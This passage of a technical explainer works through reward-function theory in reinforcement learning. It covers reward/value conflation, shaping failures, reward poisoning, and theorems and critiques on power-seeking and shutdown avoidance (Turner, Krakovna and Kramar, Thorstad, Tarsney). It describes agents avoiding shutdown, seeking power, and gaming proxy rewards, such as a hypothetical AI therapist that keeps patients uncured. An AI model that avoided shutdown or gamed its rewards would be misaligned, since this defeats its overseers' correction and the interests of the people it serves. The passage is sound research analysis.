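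The two numbers differ because the bound has to cover every process with the same discount rate and gap, including those where much smaller reward changes alter the optimal action. Suppose an agent chooses once between two endless streams of reward, one paying 1 per step and the other 0.9. At γ = 0.9 the gap is 1, so the bound guarantees that the optimal action stays the same for ε below 0.05. Lowering the first stream by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 produces a tie, so no better general bound is possible.

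The courier's routes are short, and it receives no rewards after reaching the depot. If every reward on the direct route falls by ε, that route loses (1 + 0.9)ε. If every reward on the detour rises by ε, the detour gains (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)ε. Making both changes closes the gap between the routes at ε ≈ 0.195. The bonus for the switch changes only one reward, which the courier receives once, undiscounted.

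| Rewards that may change by up to ε | Largest reduction of the gap | Going direct stays optimal for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| all, in the worst process with γ = 0.9 | 20ε | 0.045 |
| all on the courier's two routes | 4.61ε | 0.195 |
| only the reward for choosing the switch | ε | 0.9 |

### Corners and jumps

A policy's value is its visit distribution multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the visit distribution. At p = 0, the courier's two deterministic policies give two visit distributions, and its random policies fill the line segment between them. In larger processes, the possible visit distributions form a convex polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in many dimensions, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner. As the rewards change gradually, the same corner stays optimal until another ties with it.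 At the tie, all mixtures of the two are also optimal, and after the tie only the new corner is optimal.

If the courier gets a bonus b for choosing the switch, the value of Start is the larger of 9 and 8.1 + b. This value changes continuously with b, but the optimal action changes abruptly at b = 0.9. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simpler case, in which an agent on a line gets a reward of c times its position. The agent should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so changing c does not change the optimal action until c crosses 0.

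Xu proves that the optimal policy varies continuously with the rewards wherever the best action in every state is unique and remains so under small changes. With finitely many states and actions, a small enough change therefore has no effect on the policy. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can make either of them the only best one. To construct such a change, Xu adds a small amount δ to the optimal value of the chosen action and solves the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce the new values. No reward changes by more than (1 + γ)δ.

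The jump remains if the agent tosses a coin between tied actions. At p = 0.1, both of the courier's routes are worth 8.1, and a bonus of 0.001 raises the probability of the switch from 0.5 to 1. Xu shows that entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for randomness, removes the jump. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the same bonus raises the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.50025. But at p = 0 the courier then behaves like the Boltzmann-rational one described earlier, taking the detour 29% of the time and losing 0.26 on average.

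Xu uses these results to explain sudden changes in the behaviour of language models. Many answers may earn nearly the same reward, so a small penalty for length could change which kind of answer is best. But training produces an approximately optimal policy at best, so the theorems offer a possible explanation and don't establish the cause of any particular failure.

When actions are nearly tied, a small change in rewards can completely change the optimal policy, but the new policy loses little value under the original rewards unless the discount factor γ is close to 1. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of any fixed policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal for the new rewards therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the old ones.

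### A small reward for a means

Marklund and colleagues study a case in which the loss is as large as possible. Their process has the waiting, intermediate and final states described earlier, with rewards of 0, −1 and M. The agent can also choose to stay in the waiting state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability q. The agent maximises average reward per step.

The intermediate state is a means to the final one, so it has a low reward and a high value. Marklund and colleagues consider a *proxy* reward function r̂, which the agent maximises in place of the true reward r. The proxy *conflates* reward and value if there are a positive number c, a constant k and a number β above 0 and at most 1 such that, for every state s,

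c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V*(s).

Here V* is the relative value, the total by which rewards from s onwards exceed or fall short of the optimal average. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling or shifting the proxy doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

Their Theorem 1 holds for any minimum degree of conflation β\*, however small. If M is large enough and q small enough, an agent that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation goes to the intermediate state and stays there. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest possible.

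With M = 20 and q = 1/100, an agent that always moves on spends 1/1.02 of its time in the waiting state and 0.01/1.02 in each of the other two states, so its average reward is 0.01 × (20 − 1)/1.02 ≈ 0.186. If we set V* to 0 in the waiting state, it is 18.63 in the intermediate state and 19.81 in the final state. With c = 1 and k = 0, the proxies are as follows.

| β | Proxy reward, intermediate | Proxy reward, final | Average proxy reward, moving on | Average proxy reward, staying | True average of the agent's choice |
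|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | **0.186** | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | −0.019 | 19.99 | **0.196** | −0.019 | 0.186 |
| 0.06 | 0.178 | 19.99 | **0.198** | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| 0.07 | 0.374 | 19.99 | 0.200 | **0.374** | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.377 | **18.63** | −1 |

The switch happens at β ≈ 0.061. For large M and small q, the threshold is roughly q + 1/M, so with M = 1,000 and q = 0.001, a degree of conflation of 0.2% is enough. By the theorem, for any degree of conflation there are environments in which it is disastrous, but in the environment with the 0.061 threshold, a degree of 5% does no harm.

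The geometry explains the sensitivity. The fractions of time that a policy can spend in the three states form a triangle, with one corner for always waiting, one for staying in the intermediate state and one for always moving on. No policy can spend more than about 1% of its time in the final state, so the triangle is almost flat, and the corner for always moving on lies close to the side that joins the other two. Shifting the rewards slightly towards the intermediate state is enough to make staying there optimal, which raises the share of time that the agent spends there from about 1% to 100%.

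This doesn't contradict the bound on losses. Although the conflation is a small share of the mixture at the threshold, it raises the proxy reward for the intermediate state from −1 to about 0.198. This error of about 1.2 is small compared with M = 20, but it is more than six times what the agent can earn per step on average.

The result also depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. With the proxy for β = 0.07, an agent in the intermediate state would move on if its discount factor γ were below about 0.991, because the reward of nearly 20 comes on the next step and the long wait comes later. With full conflation, discounting matters much less. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth about 186 in proxy reward, compared with about 39 for moving on.

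### How human choices produce the error

Learning rewards from people's choices between single steps can cause full conflation, because the learner may recover V* plus a constant. In the example of Marklund and colleagues, a person might compare moving to the intermediate state with remaining in the waiting state. The intermediate state's relative value is 18.63 higher, so the person almost always prefers to move. The learner attributes this preference to reward alone and infers that the intermediate state's reward is 18.63 higher, although it is 1 lower.

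Their Theorem 3 states that an agent trained on the resulting proxy gets an average of −1 whenever

M > (1 + q + q²)/(1 − q²).

At q = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 1.01, so neither a huge reward nor an extremely long wait is necessary. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons that link all the states, and people whose choices follow a logistic function of the difference in value. Theorem 3 covers only comparisons of single steps. For comparisons of longer stretches of behaviour, Marklund and colleagues expect the learner to recover a mixture of reward and value, with the same bad outcome.

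There is some evidence that people judge this way. Marklund and colleagues cite 2015 work by Ho and others, who found that people teaching an agent often base their feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one, rather than on its immediate reward. An agent that treats such feedback as reward can end up staying in unrewarding states.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of human choice is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. They cite experiments by Chan and others in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Even so, the agent is guaranteed to act optimally under the true reward only once the error is small compared with the action gaps.

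Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example. They expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding states are easy to revisit, and leave a general theorem to future work. They think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

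Marklund and colleagues' closest real example is from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and others trained an agent on a learned reward function, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A video of the run shows high proxy reward as the agent climbs, which suggests conflation but isn't a measurement of it. In *Private Eye*, another game in the same study, the agent walked back and forth under a suspect's window. Marklund and colleagues attribute part of this to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

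Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients first resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. If the learned reward function gives reward for short periods of resistance and cured patients stop coming, the system may get the most reward by never going beyond the first stage.

### Rewarding progress

An agent can also collect reward for a means by going round in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, they report that they first rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Marklund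 and colleagues describe it as circling the goal.)

The slides include a small model. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent can repeat this trip forever and collect more than any fixed reward at the goal. With discounting, endless trips are worth (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²), which is about 51 at γ = 0.99 and about 501 at γ = 0.999. An agent close to the goal should therefore go to the goal at the first discount rate and go back and forth at the second.

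Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back removes the gain from round trips, since each one then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus. The bonus and penalty together are potential-based shaping without discounting, which fits the explanation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that such failures come from bonuses that aren't potential-based.

The same repair works in the three-state example. A proxy that adds V*(s') − V*(s) to the true reward adds nothing when the agent stays in the same state, so staying in the intermediate state still earns −1 per step. But the two errors differ in how large they must be to change the optimal action. In the bicycle model, a bonus below 2 would make every round trip a loss, however valuable the goal is. In the three-state example, the degree of conflation that traps the agent falls towards 0 as the final reward grows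 and the wait gets longer.

### Finding the smallest change

In *policy teaching*, an interested party tries to make an agent adopt a different policy by changing its rewards as little as possible. The same mathematics describes reward poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the rewards to force a policy on the agent.

For an original reward function R₀ and a target policy π, the problem is to choose R so as to

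minimise the size of R − R₀, subject to Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) + m for every state s and every other action a,

where the action-values use the new rewards R and m is a positive safety margin. The constraints are linear in R, like the inequalities for inverse reinforcement learning. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, give a linear program for inducing a chosen policy with limited incentives when the interested party knows the agent's reward function. For the case in which it doesn't, they develop a method that learns about the rewards indirectly.

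Which reward change is smallest depends on how the designer measures size. Suppose the designer wants the courier to take the switch at p = 0. These are the smallest changes that produce a tie, so slightly larger ones are enough to make the courier take it.

| Measure of size | Cheapest change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| largest change to any one reward | all five rewards on the two routes, by 0.195 each | 0.195 |
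| Euclidean length (square root of the sum of squares) | all five, by 0.17 to 0.21 each | 0.435 |
| sum of the absolute changes | one reward at Start, by 0.9 | 0.9 |

An employer who can only add payments cannot save money by spreading them out. Whether the employer pays the courier at Start, in the switch room or in the safe corridor, the payments must total 0.9 after discounting.

In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer who wants to rule out certain actions and doesn't mind which of the remaining policies the agent adopts. One of their results implies that if performance doesn't enter the designer's objective, the Euclidean length of the reward change is at least (1 − γ)/2 times the action gap the designer has to overcome. For the courier this lower bound is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which equals the safety bound and is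 well below the change's actual length of 0.435.

Letting the designer accept more policies can lower the cost, but it makes the lowest-cost change much harder to find. Each target policy has its own convex set of suitable reward functions, and the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of the minimum that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, had already shown that the problem is NP-hard when the interested party wants whichever policy is most valuable to itself.

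Finding the smallest reward change that makes chosen actions optimal is easy when actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose the designer wants an action with a reward of 5 to be optimal, and the three other actions have rewards of 9, 8 and 1. Raising the 5 to 9 changes the rewards by a Euclidean distance of 4. Moving the 5, the 9 and the 8 to 22/3 (about 7.33) and leaving the 1 alone changes them by only about 2.94. A small further change breaks the tie.

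For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search that starts from the best allowed policy and looks for others that can be induced with a smaller reward change. In one of their tests, three goals have rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the 50. They score each solution by the size of the reward change minus the agent's performance under the original rewards, so lower is better. Inducing the best allowed policy scored 14.96. The local search scored 3.82 by sending the agent to the goal worth 5, because the designer then mainly had to offset the difference between 5 and 10.

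## Actions that are optimal for most reward functions

Suppose the direct corridor always stops the courier (p = 1), and the safe corridor leads to a choice of three depots, A, B and C, instead of one. The courier then has four end states. Going direct leads to the stopped state, and taking the switch lets it choose among the depots. As in the model of Turner and colleagues, each end state gives its own reward at every step the courier spends there. All other states give 0. If γ is close enough to 1, the courier should go to the end state with the highest reward.

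An observer who knows only that the four rewards are different positive numbers can still count in how many cases each action is optimal. The numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Going direct is optimal in the 6 where the stopped state gets the highest number, and the switch is optimal in the other 18, where a depot gets it.

How close to 1 γ has to be depends on the reward values. With rewards of 10, 9.5, 8 and 7 and γ = 0.9, going direct gives 8.1 discounted visits to the stopped state, and the detour gives 7.29 visits to a depot. If the stopped state has the 9.5, going direct is worth 76.95 and the best depot 72.9, so the switch is optimal for 12 of the 24 assignments. Once γ exceeds 0.95, the switch is again optimal for 18.

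In those 18 cases, the courier takes the switch for the sake of different depots. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to use the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Commonly proposed examples include staying alive, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goal. Turner and colleagues prove a version of the idea for finite Markov decision processes.

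### Power and the probability of being optimal

A probability distribution D over reward functions can represent uncertainty about an agent's goal. The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that a reward function drawn from D makes it optimal. Suppose the rewards of all the courier's states are independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 0, only the next state matters, so the two actions at Start each have an optimality probability of 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the switch's optimality probability rises to 3/4.

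Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they measure by the average optimal value:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over D of [ V*(s) − R(s) ].

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. Later visits have a total discounted weight of γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives an average reward per step. With uniform rewards, a terminal state has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the safe corridor has POWER 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

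One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. Going direct leads to the corridor, which has POWER 0.5 at γ = 0.9. The switch leads to the switch room, where the next reward is a single draw and all later rewards are the best of three draws, so its POWER at the same γ is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725.

Optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER. The courier gives it up as soon as it enters a depot, just as people save money in order to spend it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with POWER 2/3. At γ = 1, going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions that gain a lot from an option can raise it, whereas optimality probability depends only on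 how many reward functions make the action optimal.

### What "most" means

POWER and optimality probability both depend on D. If D puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards only the stopped state, then the stopped state has the most POWER and going direct is certainly optimal. Turner and colleagues permute the rewards to get a result that holds for any D.

A permutation changes which state gets which reward. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its permuted versions. The courier's new environment has eight states, so a reward function with eight different values has an orbit of 40,320 members. For γ close enough to 1, the switch is optimal for three quarters of them, or 30,240. A distribution D also has an orbit, which is the set of all its permuted versions.

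An action a is optimal for *most* reward functions compared with an action b if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour a as strictly favour b. This sense of "most" is weak because it allows exact ties. Turner and colleagues therefore state separately when the reverse comparison fails, which means that in at least one orbit, more reward functions strictly favour a than strictly favour b.

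The original courier, with a single depot, gives such a tie. At p = 0, if the depot goes on earning its reward, the value of the direct route minus that of the detour is

γ × [R(corridor) − R(switch room)] + γ² × [R(depot) − R(safe corridor)].

The difference changes sign if the corridor's reward is exchanged with the switch room's, and the depot's with the safe corridor's. Every reward function that favours one route therefore has a partner that favours the other. At p = 0.5 with γ near 1, the switch is better exactly when the depot has a higher reward than the stopped state, which is true for half of the orbit if all rewards differ. The switch helps with delivery but gives the courier no new end states to choose from.

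### The copy condition and the two theorems

For an action a in state s, let F(a) be the set of visit distributions of all policies that take a in s. F(a) *contains a copy* of F(b) if exchanging certain pairs of states turns every visit distribution in F(b) into one in F(a). Informally, the agent can do everything after a that it can do after b, with those pairs of states exchanged.

Suppose that a and b are the only actions, and that some reward function makes b strictly better. Now exchange the rewards of the paired states. By following the copied routes, the agent can earn at least as much after a as it could earn after b before the exchange. And whatever it can earn after b now, it could already have earned after a under the old rewards. So

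new value of a ≥ old value of b > old value of a ≥ new value of b,

and a is now strictly better. Different reward functions have different partners under the exchange, so at least as many members of the orbit favour a as favour b.

If there are other actions in s, the exchange might make one of them better than both. The theorem therefore has two hypotheses:

- F(a) contains a copy of F(b);
- from s, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a or b only by taking a, b or an action with the same transition probabilities as one of them.

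Under these conditions, a is optimal for most reward functions compared with b, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If b cannot lead back to s, the copy condition is enough for a to seek at least as much POWER as b for most distributions. If a also allows a visit distribution that is both outside the copy and uniquely best for some reward function and discount rate, the reverse comparisons fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

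Exact copies are rare because the routes have to match step by step. The other main theorem does not require matching routes, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward. It uses a policy's long-run distribution, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. Let X and Y be two sets of long-run distributions that the agent can bring about from s. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, and that no state visited in X or Y is also visited in any distribution outside X and Y that is uniquely best for some reward function. Then, for most reward functions, the highest average reward is at least as likely to be achieved in X as in Y.

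It follows that if an agent can reach three or more states in which it can stay forever, then for each of these states, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to end up there. The agent may still pass through the state, as a robot may stop in the middle of a room for a moment and move on. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if shutdown is a terminal state, the agent can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown altogether.

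### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an agent that can shut down, enter a room on its left, or enter a room on its right. It can't reverse any of these choices. From the entrance of each room, the agent can go to an upper or a lower place, and it can then move between the two. In the right room it can stay in either place. In the left room it can stay only in the lower place, because it always has to move back down from the upper one.

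Swapping each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right room turns every route on the left into a route on the right. The right room also lets the agent stay in the upper place, an option the left room lacks. Compared with going left, going right is therefore optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, and it also seeks more POWER.

We can calculate how large the differences are when the rewards are independent and uniform. The POWER column gives the value for the lower place in each room.

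| Choice | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Chance of being optimal as γ → 0 | Chance of being optimal as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right room | 0.667 | 33% | 47% |
| left room | 0.588 | 33% | 29% |
| shutdown | 0.5 | 33% | 24% |

The left room does slightly better than shutdown because an agent that likes the upper place can visit it at every other step.

The comparison with shutdown holds only for average reward. With discounting, the copy condition fails, because shutdown starts on the next step and the agent needs two steps to reach a place in the room where it can stay. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises the use of these theorems, states that going left also ranks above shutdown at every discount rate (Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*), but this is false for the eight reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven. If the left entrance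 or the lower left place has the 0, shutdown is optimal and going left isn't. If shutdown has the 0, going left is optimal and shutdown isn't. In the other five cases the two are equally good. So for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is better than going left for two of the reward functions and worse for one. For average reward the entrance doesn't matter, so each is better for one.

The example also limits what one can infer for γ near 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work. If a reward function has a single best place to end up, the result is straightforward, because a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest average reward. But in the example, several places tie for the best average,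 so the reward at the entrance determines which action is optimal, however close γ is to 1.

Such ties have probability zero when the rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of an earlier version of the paper, does give a result for that case when γ is near 1. One example uses the rules of tic-tac-toe with random rewards for the final positions. In one position, five final positions can still be reached after one of the moves, and every other move ends the game. The move that continues the game is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each of the others is optimal for 10%.

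### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the analysis from optimal agents to any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and assigns probabilities to outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter for which A is more likely than B into one for which B is more likely than A. If the procedure is retargetable in this way, then in every orbit, at least as many parameters make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

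If n permutations do this, and the permuted parameters are all different and all belong to the set under consideration, then B wins at least n times as often as A. In the courier's new environment, swapping the stopped state's reward with that of A, B or C gives three such permutations, which matches the ratio of 18 to 6.

Many procedures qualify. An agent that picks an end state at random is more likely to pick a depot than the stopped state, whatever the rewards are. An agent that always chooses the *lowest* reward also takes the switch in 18 of the 24 cases, because the lowest of four numbers is as likely to be at a depot as the highest. An agent that always goes direct is not retargetable, because changing the rewards doesn't change its choice.

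This breadth makes the theorem less informative about power. Turner and Tadepalli's warm-up example is the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. A program that greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward chooses something other than "down" for at least four times as many permutations as it chooses "down". This follows from the number of actions, and the same is true of each of the other four. A conclusion about power requires the added premise that the larger set of outcomes is available only to an agent that stays alive or keeps its options open. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

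Another problem is that a program trained on a reward function won't necessarily try to maximise that reward in new situations. In a May 2023 note, Turner wrote that his informal account was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it relied on an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by assuming that the agent learns a goal during training, meaning an internal representation of which outcomes to favour. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals that fit the rewards the agent received, and assume that the agent's goal is a uniform random draw from this set. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove that one can retarget the agent away from shutdown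 without changing any reward in the training data, and conclude that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose that training only took the courier to depot A. In a new layout, A is closed, the direct route leads to the stopped state, and the switch leads to B or C. The training data put no limits on the rewards of these three end states, so any exchange of those rewards is compatible with what the courier experienced. Four of the six possible orderings favour the switch. This argument only uses permutations that yield goals training could have produced. Its weak point is the assumption that these goals are equally likely, since training may be much more likely to produce some of them than others, for example simpler ones.

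### What permutations show about an actual agent

Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their sense of "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, while designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks this concedes too much. An agent maximises its own reward function, and the number of permutations that favour another action doesn't affect what it does. The count could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the permuted functions. Thorstad's counterexample is a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values describes a person who prefers robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most permutations favour a crime,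 but it doesn't make the actual person more likely to commit one. He expects that a highly intelligent agent with reasonable training would likewise learn not to prefer harming people to being shut down.

The example shows that the count is not a probability without an account of where the reward function comes from. It doesn't establish the probability, which depends on how reliably training produces the intended values. The theorems don't address that reliability. Krakovna and Kramar's model is a partial reply, since it at least excludes goals that conflict with the training rewards.

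Thorstad also separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help to achieve many goals, a stronger one is that many agents would pursue it, and the strongest is that they would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

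An agent may not take an action just because it is useful, but this is less of a problem for the theorems than for informal arguments. In a Markov decision process, the reward function contains everything the agent cares about, so an optimal action is one that the agent chooses after weighing all the drawbacks. An aversion to robbery would be represented as a low reward for it. But a permutation can move that low reward to some harmless state, so the strength of this objection depends on which permutations are realistic.

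In either case, the strongest claim is not established. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and Thorstad points out that it may want this ability in order to benefit humanity.

### Dreamland and the counting of states

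Thorstad's other argument uses the theorem against its usual application. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move freely within but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, so entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If the courier's direct route led to 12 such states instead of the stopped state, there would be 15 end states. With γ near 1, going direct would then be optimal for 12/15, or 80%, of the ways to assign different rewards to them.

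Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli's conditions help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose the courier can only have reward functions that give all 12 dream states the same reward. Swapping one dream state's reward with a depot's then produces a reward function outside the permitted set, so the argument for Dreamland fails. Counting Dreamland as a single end state makes going direct optimal for only a quarter of the assignments, as before. Defenders can therefore take the second option, but they must then say which differences between states an agent could care about, and the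 theorems don't determine that.

The same question comes up for ordinary shutdown. A model could record which of five tiles the courier stops on. If the courier can choose the tile, there are eight end states, and the switch is optimal for only three eighths of the assignments. One reply is that modellers can't divide up states as they please, because once an agent's actions and way of perceiving its surroundings are fixed, the world determines which states it can distinguish and reach. But designers choose how to build the agent, so two designs for the same task may give different counts.

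In an extreme case, the state records everything the agent has done, so no two routes lead to the same state. If every state also offers the same number of actions until a fixed last step, all actions lead to equally many possible futures, and no action is optimal for a strict majority of the reward functions in any orbit. A program that only outputs text, and whose state consists only of that text, is an example.

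John Wentworth, in a review published with *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, objected that MDPs don't divide the world into separate parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them. He would look for the few nearby variables that affect anything far away, because agents with different distant aims would all try to control those. Turner agreed, and compared his theorems to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which derive facts about a group's structure from its size but don't help when the size is unknown.

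### Degrees of convergence

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't count power among them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that this tendency supports a much weaker conclusion than the usual argument needs. Disempowering humans may remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Agents that tend to preserve options also need not tend to make them as secure as possible. Gallow also warns that some definitions make power trivially useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up.

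In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) investigates what remains true when we know nothing about the agent's goal. He uses finite decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. The agent cares only about which of at least three possible final outcomes occurs. It maximises expected utility and knows that its utilities won't change. Tarsney treats these utilities as random and assumes that permuting them doesn't change their probability, that every region of possible utilities has positive probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

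A ranking of situations then represents a convergent instrumental goal in one of three senses. Given two options, a random agent is

- at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one (*weak* convergence);
- more likely to choose it (*strict* convergence);
- certain to choose it, in the sense of probability 1 (*absolute* convergence).

Strict convergence can still be a very slight tendency, since any probability above one half is enough.

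Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He compares four ways one set can be larger than another.

| The more powerful situation offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| all the lotteries of the other, and more | strict |
| all the lotteries of the other, with room to vary each one in every direction | absolute |
| all the lotteries of the other after a permutation of the outcomes, and more | weak |
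| the same after a permutation, with room to vary each one in every direction | strict |

Convergence is absolute when the larger set leaves room to move in every direction from the lotteries in the smaller set. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can then always improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

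A permuted copy alone guarantees only weak convergence. In Tarsney's example, one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other gives a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so it contains a permuted copy of the first option and an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first option, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses the second, so each option is chosen with probability one half.

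Survival nearly fits the first row of the table. If an agent that survives can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, it loses no lotteries by surviving. The courier does lose lotteries by taking the switch, because it can no longer end up in the stopped state. If the courier could also halt voluntarily in the safe corridor, it would have all the lotteries of the direct route and more. An agent also loses no lotteries by getting free information, since it can ignore it.

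Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and these rankings may then not rank the options. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations can avoid this. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

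| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent almost certainly prefers to rule out an outcome if nearly all the probability is on agents that are easy to please, and to make one more likely if nearly all of it is on agents that are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow both distributions, so no ranking of the two options, including a tie, predicts the choice for every distribution. Any complete measure of power therefore either fails to predict behaviour in some cases or relies on information about the agent's goals.

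Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as in any other situation, whatever its utilities are. Since expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that most expected utility maximisers would be tempted by such power, unless their prospects without it are very good or seeking it has large downsides.

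The two kinds of agent in the table show how much this exception depends on prospects. Suppose all four outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing. It can instead try to gain absolute power, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise leads to its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent has an expected utility of 1/4 if it does nothing, so it tries if q is above 1/4. The easy-to-please agent already has an expected utility of 3/4, so it tries only if q is above 3/4. If many agents of similar strength hold each other in check, q may be too low for either kind to try, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence would then be of relatively little use for predicting how they behave.

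Gaining power in this sense doesn't always take it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever any other suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He expects agents to be at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the exact conditions to future work.

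## Reward functions that can change while the agent acts

A designer who compares two reward functions before a run is comparing two separate decision problems, and in each the agent keeps one goal throughout. But if the goal can change during the run and the agent knows it, the agent's choices may affect which goal it has later.

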